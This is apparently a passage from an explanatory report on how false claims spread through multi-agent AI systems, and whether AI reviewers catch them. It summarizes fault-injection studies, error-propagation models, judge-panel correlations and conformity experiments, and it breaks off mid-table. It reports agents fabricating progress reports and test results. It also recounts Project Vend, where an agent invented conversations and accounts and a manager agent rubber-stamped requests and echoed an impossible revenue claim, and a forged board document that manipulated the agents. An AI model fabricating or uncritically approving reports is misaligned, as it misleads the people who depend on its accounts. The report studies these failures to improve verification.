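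Even here, the check would accept eight recordings of people saying nothing useful, and it doesn't measure whether anyone liked the new page. Someone could spend an hour watching two recordings chosen at random, which would more often than not catch an agent that had filled the folder mostly with worthless videos.

### What repairs have achieved so far

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, which arranges agents as a software company. Clearer role instructions, including who had the final word, raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. A further check against the task's overall goal, not just the details of the code, raised it to 40.6%. The test had only 32 tasks, so these scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks, and the improvement of five could be partly due to luck. Changes to another system, AG2, helped with some models but not others.

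The ChatDev result is also weaker evidence for external checks than it may seem. The added check was a loop that ended when an agent approved the work, so it improved review by agents but didn't compare anything with the system state. The experiment also measured how many tasks were solved, not whether the agents' reports were true.

Fault injection gives a more controlled test. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so researchers introduce them on purpose and watch the effects. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems by changing the instructions, rewriting what agents said and rerouting messages. The systems were MetaGPT, which wrote short programs, Table-Critic, which answered questions about tables, and Camel, which shopped in a simulated online store. Each ran on GPT-5 and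 on the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

Their main measure is a robustness score. Of the tasks that a system solves when left alone, it gives the share that the system still solves with the fault. These are the scores for MetaGPT:

| Fault | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or broken format in a tool call | over 90% | over 90% |
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44% | 56% |
| Invented or altered fact | 23% | 45% |
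| Contradictory or vague instructions | under 14% | under 14% |
| Order to trust colleagues without checking | 0% | 0% |

The contrast between broken tool calls and invented facts supports the design view. When a tool call fails, the software returns an error and the agent tries again, but an invented fact produces no error, and the next agent builds on it. Jia and colleagues point out that such facts are correct in form and wrong only in meaning, so simple rules don't catch them. For example, a rule requiring every progress report to contain a figure and a date would accept "performance up 40% as of Wednesday". The comparison is imperfect because a false fact may also be harder to correct once an agent has noticed it.

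The low scores for vague instructions mainly reflect missing information rather than the agents' ability. One of the changes replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately", and no agent, however good, could reliably guess the original order from that. A more useful finding from the logs is that some agents noticed the instructions were vague but had no way to ask what they meant. Giving agents a way to ask is an easy fix.

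Jia and colleagues also credit two design features, a shared message pool and a judge agent, with large benefits. After losing important information, Camel kept about 67% of its solved tasks, while MetaGPT, whose agents can all look up earlier messages in a shared pool, kept over 90%. When given unworkable plans, Table-Critic kept over 89%, about 45 points more than MetaGPT's lower score, because a judge agent sent faulty work back for correction. But the systems had different jobs, and it may be easier to recover from a bad plan for reading a table than from one for writing a program. The shared pool also did little against invented facts, since it stores false messages along with true ones.

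Table-Critic's protection depended on the judge's instructions. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust another agent's answers unconditionally, then put errors into those answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved before, but with GPT-5 it solved only 6% of them. GPT-5, the stronger model, followed the harmful instruction more strictly. Few companies would write such an instruction, but a role prompt that asks an agent to be supportive and keep the project moving might have a similar, milder effect, which a check run by a program would avoid.

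*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an earlier fault-injection study, reports that letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector agent recovered, at best, 96.4% of faulty agents' errors. Like the ChatDev loop, these methods rely on agents to judge other agents. Jia and colleagues recommend combining quick checks of form and consistency between pipeline steps with comparison against independent sources, including the actual environment. Only comparison with the environment would have exposed the invented user testing.

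None of these experiments counted false progress reports before and after a repair. They show that design can change how many tasks a group completes, and that agents recover well from errors that produce a signal. These results make it reasonable to infer, but do not show, that checking reports against the system state would prevent most false claims from spreading.

### Work that has no cheap check

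Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that no single method of verification works in every field. Programs are unusually easy to check because running them can reveal failures, but much office work can't be tested this way.

Some claims, such as forecasts, can't be fully checked by a program. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A program could have tested whether the cited sources existed, but not whether the probability was sensible. Even the eventual outcome is weak evidence of whether a single estimate of 70% was sensible. Judgments about strategy, design and hiring are hard to check for the same reason. Some other claims can be checked, but only by imposing on someone. The only sure way to learn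 what Heifer thought of the benefits tool was to ask the charity, which had already said no.

Another difficulty is that checking each sentence of a report doesn't reveal what the report omits. For research write-ups like those that Owen and Bye examined, a company could require a complete list of runs from the computer's log. But if an agent interviews ten customers and summarizes only the four who were pleased, the company has no comparable log unless it records the interviews and someone reviews them all.

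Sometimes agents fail because they lack ability. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, agrees that many failures between agents require structural changes and can't be fixed with better prompts. But he also points to Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed for an answer. The agents organized themselves sensibly and exchanged the right information but failed to combine it, a failure that a check could catch but not fix.

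When a program can test only a proxy for the real goal, agents may also learn to satisfy the proxy. For example, a check of the user count would have included the testers that Saul tried to buy for its app. Counting only users who return after a month would be a better test, but the result would arrive long after the agent's deadline.

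## Do errors grow or shrink as reports pass from agent to agent?

Experiments on groups of agents seem to give opposite answers, in large part because they measure different things. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents that work independently. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an error score falls by more than a third as an answer passes through three agents. The rest of the difference depends mainly on how often the receiving agent corrects a false claim.

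### A simple model of a handoff

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a report contains many separate claims, and a new agent rewrites it at each handoff. Each true claim becomes false with probability p, and the agent corrects each false one with probability c. If f(t) is the false share after t handoffs, then

f(t + 1) = f(t)(1 − c) + (1 − f(t))p

Here f(t)(1 − c) is the share of claims that were false and stay false, and (1 − f(t))p is the share that were true and go wrong. The false share stops changing when corrections and new errors balance, which happens at p/(p + c). Each handoff shrinks the distance from that level by a factor of 1 − p − c. With p = 0.05, the model gives these results:

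| False share at the start | c | After one handoff | After three | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 13.5% | 19% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 56% | 50% | 33% |

The top and bottom rows use identical agents, but these agents make a good report worse and a bad report better. An experiment that starts with poor drafts will therefore tend to find that reports improve, while one that starts with accurate drafts will tend to find that they get worse.

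The model leaves out a lot. It treats claims as independent, although an agent that calculates a growth rate from a wrong figure produces a second false claim. It holds p and c constant, but a claim may become harder to correct as colleagues build on it. It omits deletion, which can lower the share of false claims without anyone learning the truth. It gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented round of user testing. It follows one report along a single chain of agents, whereas an agent in a group chat may hear the same claim from several colleagues.

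### How one claim takes over a group

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the group chat by following a single false claim and counting the agents that have adopted it. An agent has adopted a claim if its output states it, implies it or depends on it. The developer agent in the made-up booking company therefore adopts the false claim about user testing when it redesigns the payment page, even if it never mentions a test.

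Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and S(t) the average over all agents. The group has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. A brief spike doesn't count. Adoption follows this equation:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every colleague j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a colleague who holds the claim passes it on in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. δ corresponds to c in the simpler model, and the expression in square brackets replaces p and grows with the number of convinced colleagues.

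Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a group in which all agents read each other's messages. An agent with one convinced colleague then has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in the next round, and an agent with four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The equation treats the four messages as independent attempts, even if all four colleagues got the claim from the same place. In that case, the increase is mutual reinforcement, because the other three messages add no evidence.

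Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a rare claim to start spreading, βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the map of who reads whom. With five agents, it is 4 if they all read each other, 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a manager, and 0 in a one-way chain. The condition therefore predicts no growth in a chain, but in the test of a chain the tracked item reached 92% of the agents. Although a chain has no loops in which a claim can circulate, agents can still pass the claim along to the end. The condition is a poor guide for pipelines, and Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic.

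They estimated β and δ by tracking a random codeword through 20 trials of each arrangement, with five agents and five rounds. The equation fitted the results closely, with δ between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped the codeword. The codeword contradicted nothing, so agents had no reason to correct it, and the low δ is weak evidence of how they treat false claims.

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test in six frameworks, with three or four agents each, using an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did, even though the groups included reviewers. However, the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to trust. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result in most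 settings. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculations, where it did so 47% of the time. An invented progress report falls between these cases, since it arrives as an ordinary message but comes from the colleague who is supposed to know how the work is going.

It also matters where in the group the claim starts:

| Framework | Infection rate, error starts with the manager | Infection rate, error starts with a worker |
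|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports a similar pattern. A single leader limited the spread of errors, while a group in which everyone exchanged answers amplified them. But a leader's own mistakes can do more damage because they pass to everyone. In the paper's math tests, a faulty solver lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, and making the planner faulty as well lowered it to 12%. At the booking company, the invented user testing probably became much more dangerous when the manager agent copied it into the team log.

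Xie and colleagues also argue that false claims become harder to reverse over time. Groups had built up an average of 1.0 round of false context when the correction came at round 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at round 6. This measure would grow with any delay, even if every late correction worked immediately. The AI Village is better evidence that late corrections can fail, because its agents kept searching for a nonexistent contact list after people had denied that it existed.

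### Tracing each claim to its origin

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agents and records which claims derive from which. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones goes through. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its sender to be rewritten, along with the conflicting evidence. A claim that does neither goes through with an "uncertain" label in the fast mode. In the strict mode, the program first uses a language model to check it against a knowledge base.

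Averaged over three frameworks, these were the results:

| Method | Final results free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The researchers disguised the claims in two-thirds of these tests, for example as company policy, so the benefit for ordinary mistakes is probably smaller. With undisguised false claims, self-review alone kept 73% to 100% of results clean, depending on the framework, and the strict mode kept 92.5% to 100% clean.

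A version of the program that flagged false claims but did not stop them kept only 3% of results clean, compared with 2% for no remedy, and used almost five times as many tokens. A company that adds warnings to doubtful reports but still delivers them may therefore gain very little. The program also needs a source of confirmed facts.

### What the factor of 17 measures

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Of these, 180 covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning and office work, and 80 covered software and command-line tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none was newer than the GPT-5 generation. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget.

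The factor of 17.2 is not a count of false claims. Kim and colleagues define it as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in the agents' logs. They also define a plainer measure, which divides a group's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates they report imply slightly lower values:

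| Arrangement | Extra-work factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers who debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. In a statistical model that covered all the results and controlled for measures such as efficiency, the extra-work factor had no significant effect on success.

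A more basic problem with using the 17.2 as evidence about handoffs is that the independent agents never sent each other a message. Each worked alone, and the system then joined their answers without comparing them. Their poor result shows the harm of not comparing answers.

Factual errors were 22.7% less common on average in groups that compared answers than with a single agent. For example, single agents overlooked something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while groups with a central coordinator did so in 8.3%. These coordinated groups have an "amplification" factor of 4.4, so a factor of that size can occur even when errors fall.

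Groups did much worse than single agents on sequential tasks, where each step depends on the one before. In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, a single agent solved 56.8% of the tasks and the groups solved between 17.0% and 34.6%, which is 39% to 70% fewer. Judging by the logs, the groups seem to have done worse because they divided the work unnecessarily. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A coordinated group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Their messages then used up a budget that the agents needed for the task.

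This loss comes from dividing the work, and it can occur even when no agent makes a false claim. It was again largest among the independent agents, which exchanged no messages. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

### A score that falls

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. The questions covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own answer. To score an answer, a program split it into claims, compared them with reference facts and combined the result with a language model's judgment. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two.

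The hallucination score can penalize a true statement that doesn't resemble any of the reference facts, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. A separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly over the same three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. On average, each handoff improved the hallucination score, lowering it by 0.072, but also lowered accuracy by 0.008 and quality by 0.017.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next:

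| What happened at a handoff | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected the claim | 35.2% |
| It made a false claim less wrong | 19.4% |
| It kept a false claim as it was | 21.3% |
| It made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| It deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| It spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |

The remaining 1.6% changed their meaning. Correction was the most common outcome, but deletion also lowered the score. An agent can lower it by cutting every doubtful sentence, without any new information about the subject.

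The fall in the main experiment could partly reflect a difference between models, because the models seem always to have answered in the same order. LLaMA-3-70B's overall average of 0.272413 is identical to the third agent's, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. A further test used all six orders. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 scores about 0.42 when it answers first, so it did improve after reading two other drafts, but by roughly 0.09 rather than the main experiment's 0.15. Its accuracy hardly changed. Passing a text between agents can therefore reduce errors, but by less than the main experiment suggests.

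These conditions also made errors easier to correct. If one agent misstates where photosynthesis takes place, the next has probably learned the right answer in training, but it won't have learned about a colleague's recent work that way.

### When only one agent sees the source

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a situation closer to the start-up's. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst agent did calculations with them, a writer agent turned the results into prose, and a reviewer agent checked the text. Only the researcher agent saw the filings. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures after the researcher agent's step, moving dollar amounts by 15% to 40%, and followed them through the chain.

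With no added checks, 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report. The number of errors fell even though no later agent could look anything up, presumably in part because the writer agent left some figures out. But a surviving error can produce new ones. In an example from the paper, the true cost of goods is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer agent attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions. Counting only surviving figures would give one error here, but the report would contain a wrong cost, a wrong trend and an explanation for an increase that didn't happen.

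Singh and Pawar argue that errors also become harder to detect. GPT-4o, judging without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures right after the researcher agent's step and 50.9% in the final report. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both percentages are out of all 346 figures, including any that had already been dropped from the text and so could not be flagged.

They also tested a program that compared figures with the filings. Only 16.2% of the false figures survived when it ran after every handoff and passed corrections on, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. But the check at the end could only flag errors, since no later agent was there to correct them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A company could send a flagged report back, though other agents might already have used the wrong figure in their calculations.

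### When the next agent has the evidence

Access to the source should help agents correct errors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated a single handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent answered a question, and a second received its message along with enough evidence to work out the answer itself. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and showed the second agent either no message, the real one, or one with the opposite conclusion.

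The test covered five receiving models and five sets of questions. The second agent could answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases, but in 297 of them (11.1%) it gave a wrong answer after reading the message. This rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. Messages also corrected answers that would have been wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. When the second agent had the evidence, a message changed its accuracy by −0.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error from −4.1 to +3.3.

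Correction can be rare, as it was in one set of questions on writing database queries. In 92 cases the message was wrong. The second agent would have answered 17 of these correctly by itself, but it got only 6 right after reading the message, a correction rate of about 7%. Most of the failures reflect a lack of ability, since the agent would have got 75 of the 92 wrong anyway. The other 11 are more worrying, because the agent had the evidence and could use it. The agents in the Helios simulation likewise failed to act on evidence they had.

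A message with a wrong final answer can also help the agent that receives it, if the message includes the reasoning. Kimi K2.6 wrote much longer messages than the small model that sent most of the others. On 69 questions that the second agent could not answer alone, Kimi's messages raised the second agent's score by 19 points even though Kimi's final answers were wrong. When the messages helped, Kimi's working usually contained the right answer. A one-line status report such as "user testing done" contains no working for the next agent to use.

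These rates can be compared with an earlier result from Liu's text games, where agents passed on short notes about the rules:

| Task | What the next agent could consult | False items corrected per handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers on general knowledge (Jamshidi and colleagues) | All earlier drafts and its own knowledge | 35% |
| Passing on the rules of a game (Liu) | The previous note and one round of play | 16% |
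| Writing database queries (Gong and colleagues) | A description of the database | 7% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Jamshidi and colleagues counted all the claims they tracked and Gong and colleagues counted whole answers. The range is still wide enough to matter. If agents made 5% of true claims false at each handoff in all three settings, the share of false claims in the simple model would settle at 12%, 24% and 43%.

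The type of task probably explains part of the range. An agent that rewrites an article has to look at every sentence and criticize the previous draft. An agent that receives a progress report usually has a different job, such as redesigning a page. It treats the report as a starting point and can do its job well without asking whether the report is true.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments varied the task, the evidence and the starting error rate together. A better test would use a simulated company with complete records, so that every claim in a report is known to be true or false. Some reports would start with 10% of their claims false and others with 60%. The next agent would either rewrite the report or use it to make a decision, and it would either have access to the records or see only the report. This gives eight conditions, each with a chain of perhaps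 ten agents.

The false claims should include some that agents made up themselves, because planted ones may be easier or harder to spot. Planted claims are still useful because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* points out, deliberately inserted faults make an experiment controllable and repeatable. Each model should take every position in the chain equally often. For comparison, a single agent should reread and revise its own report the same number of times, to separate the effect of passing work to a colleague from that of going over it again.

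After every handoff, the researchers would record whether each claim was kept, corrected, deleted or newly false, and which decisions depended on a false claim. They could then estimate p and c directly. About 200 false claims per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a correction rate of 10% from one of 20%, if the claims were independent. The study should use current models, since Gong and colleagues relied largely on GPT-4o-mini, and Singh and Pawar used it for part of their work.

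If the simple model is roughly right, reports that start with 10% and 60% of their claims false should approach the same level under the same conditions. If agents reinforce each other, the correction rate should fall as more of them repeat a claim, and reports that start with many false claims should keep a high share of them. Comparing agents with and without access to the records would show whether access is enough to get false claims corrected. If agents correct them only when asked to rewrite the report, a company would also have to make checking part of somebody's job.

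## Do AI managers and reviewers catch false reports?

AI managers and reviewers catch some false reports, but usually far fewer than you would expect from how many of them are checking. A second agent often runs on the same model as the first, reads the same summary and tends to accept it. It catches more when it has something the report's author lacked, such as access to the records themselves or an underlying model that makes different mistakes.

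There is still a good case for review, because a reviewer has no earlier statement of its own to defend and its whole job is to look for faults. In the simulated discount approvals, later steps in the workflow corrected most of the false decisions, and in the AI Village one agent caught another's misreported vote count by counting again. But in Shen and colleagues' software team, an agent approved a strategy that conflicted with its own work.

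### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose a company's agents write 100 false progress reports, each of three reviewers catches half of them, and one objection is enough to stop a report. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, about 12 reports get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). If all three miss the same reports, 50 get through, because the second and third reviewers catch only the reports that the first also catches.

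The 12.5% also depends on the rule that one objection is enough to stop a report. If two of the three reviewers have to object, half of the false reports get through even when the reviewers are independent. But the one-objection rule also stops more true reports. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of true reports, three independent reviewers will hold up 27% of them. A company can limit this problem by treating an objection as a reason to check the records, not as a rejection.

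Researchers usually measure shared blind spots by comparing reviewers two at a time, which can be misleading. Here are two made-up teams that each review four false reports, A to D:

| | Reviewer 1 misses | Reviewer 2 misses | Reviewer 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | A, B | A, C | A, D | A |
| Blue team | A, B | A, C | B, C | None |

Every reviewer misses half of the false reports, and any two reviewers on the same team miss exactly one report in common. The two teams are therefore identical on any measure based on pairs of reviewers, but the red team lets a quarter of the false reports through and the blue team stops them all.

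Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point. A vote among models, or a program that picks one model's answer, can't be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the rate at which every model fails on the same question. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, though with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. These models were solving problems, not reviewing reports, but a vote among reviewers likewise can't catch a false claim that fools all of them.

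### How many opinions a panel provides

Two studies from 2026 measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Both used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ is 0, and as only one if ρ is 1.

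In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked judges how two short texts were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
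| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open-weight ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than three independent ones.

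Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally good judges with independent errors would have been right almost always. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. The whole panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less strongly.

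Getting a second opinion from another company's model doesn't solve the problem. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers as among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

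A weaker model can be more useful as a second opinion than a stronger one. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Whether adding small models improves the verdict depends on how good the leading models already are. In the same test, three leading models from different providers scored 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the leading models 68.0%.

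### Project Vend and its AI chief executive

Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, put a manager agent in charge of a real business. In its first phase, in spring 2025, an agent called Claudius alone ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also invented a restocking conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Its notes later described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

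Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the project's second phase, in which Claudius received newer models, better tools and a boss. The boss was an agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and was meant partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it on Slack. Cash also announced that it had to approve all financial decisions.

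Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that these refunds and credits gave up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Without the underlying counts, we cannot tell whether the shop gave up more or less revenue overall.

Cash was a poor reviewer. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Some may have been reasonable, since a shop should refund a faulty order, but at that rate anyone making such requests would come to expect approval.

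Cash didn't always get its own figures right either. In one message, it praised Claudius for "excellent execution" and set a revenue target of $15,000, of which the shop had earned $2,649.20. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

The two agents also sometimes talked all night, drifting into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash, the manager, announced that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius, the worker, called this perfect and repeated the figures in a list of "ultimate completion metrics", although the shop had machines on only two continents. Together, the two messages made an impossible claim look like a confirmed result, whatever the $527 referred to. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer prompts.

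The clearest example of the agents' shared blind spot began when an engineer jokingly asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Claudius saw no problem, and neither did Cash, which ran on the same model and called the idea brilliant. Cash canceled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Another new colleague, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, with its own tools and products. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, based on Anthropic's charts, that Clothius's stress balls earned a margin above 40%, while its branded hats sold at a heavy loss. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear division of work, which left Claudius free to sell food and drinks. This is evidence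 that specialist agents help, but not that supervisors do, because Clothius did not review anyone's work.

As The Decoder interprets it, the shop made steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash and gives more credit to procedures, describing the lesson as a rediscovery that "bureaucracy matters". Claudius now had to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic.

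This judgment comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staff over the same months, and customers got tired of asking for deals. The explanation is still plausible because research gives an agent new information, while a boss with the same model and the same messages has little to add. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has kept the hierarchy in its later businesses, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. This resembles the division of labor with Clothius more than supervision by Cash.

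### The forged board document

In mid-November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine for three weeks in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. The first version, which had no boss, gave away almost all its stock and bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It also told a journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she went to look for it.

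After a week, Anthropic installed the newer model and put Cash in charge. Cash ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then Katherine Long, a reporter, showed Claudius a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring joy to the newsroom. She also showed it invented minutes of a board meeting, which said the board had suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after they discussed it, and everything was free again.

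Long set out to deceive the agents, so the trial is weak evidence of how often they would go wrong in ordinary work. Cash reviewed the claim by discussing it with the agent that had delivered it, which had no independent knowledge of any board. A message to Andon Labs would have established whether the claim was true. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, which would make it easier to lose track of its instructions. That could explain why Claudius gave in, but part of a manager's job is to catch such lapses.

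### Agreeing with the majority

A reviewer that would have spotted a false report when working alone may accept it after seeing that others have. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many repeated it. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it preferred. It then chose between words, first without other answers and later after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. With ten others, the share of trials in which it picked their word rose by these amounts:

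| The others' word | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote itself | 49 |
| One it never wrote, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 |
| One it never wrote, fairly close in meaning | 24 |
| One it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 |

Just one other participant raised the first figure by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. For words that the models sometimes wrote themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73.

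Several words can fit such a gap, so following the group is often harmless. It is more worrying with progress reports, because invented ones are usually plausible. Reviewers might reject a claim that a three-person start-up had tested its app on a million users, but accept a false claim that it ran eight test sessions on Friday.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on questions with one right answer. After seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3% of cases, well below the roughly 32% that Asch found in people. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

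In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group had no effect on conformity. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4%. A company that adds one dissenting reviewer to a team of AI agents, as a human board might, therefore can't assume that the others will conform less.

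Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped more, cutting conformity by half to 6.7%. Telling a reviewer that a report comes from another team might also make the reviewer more critical. But Soffer and colleagues point out that the models discounted outsiders without checking the facts, so they would presumably distrust true reports as well.

### When agents argue

Debate is supposed to fix this, because agents see each other's reasoning as well as their conclusions. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this idea with teams of ten copies of the same small model. All ten answered a question, revised their answers twice and voted. In a debate, each copy read the other nine answers before revising. In one comparison, the copies reread only their own work. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of the arguments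 from the effect of a longer prompt.

| Model and questions | Debate | Own work only | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
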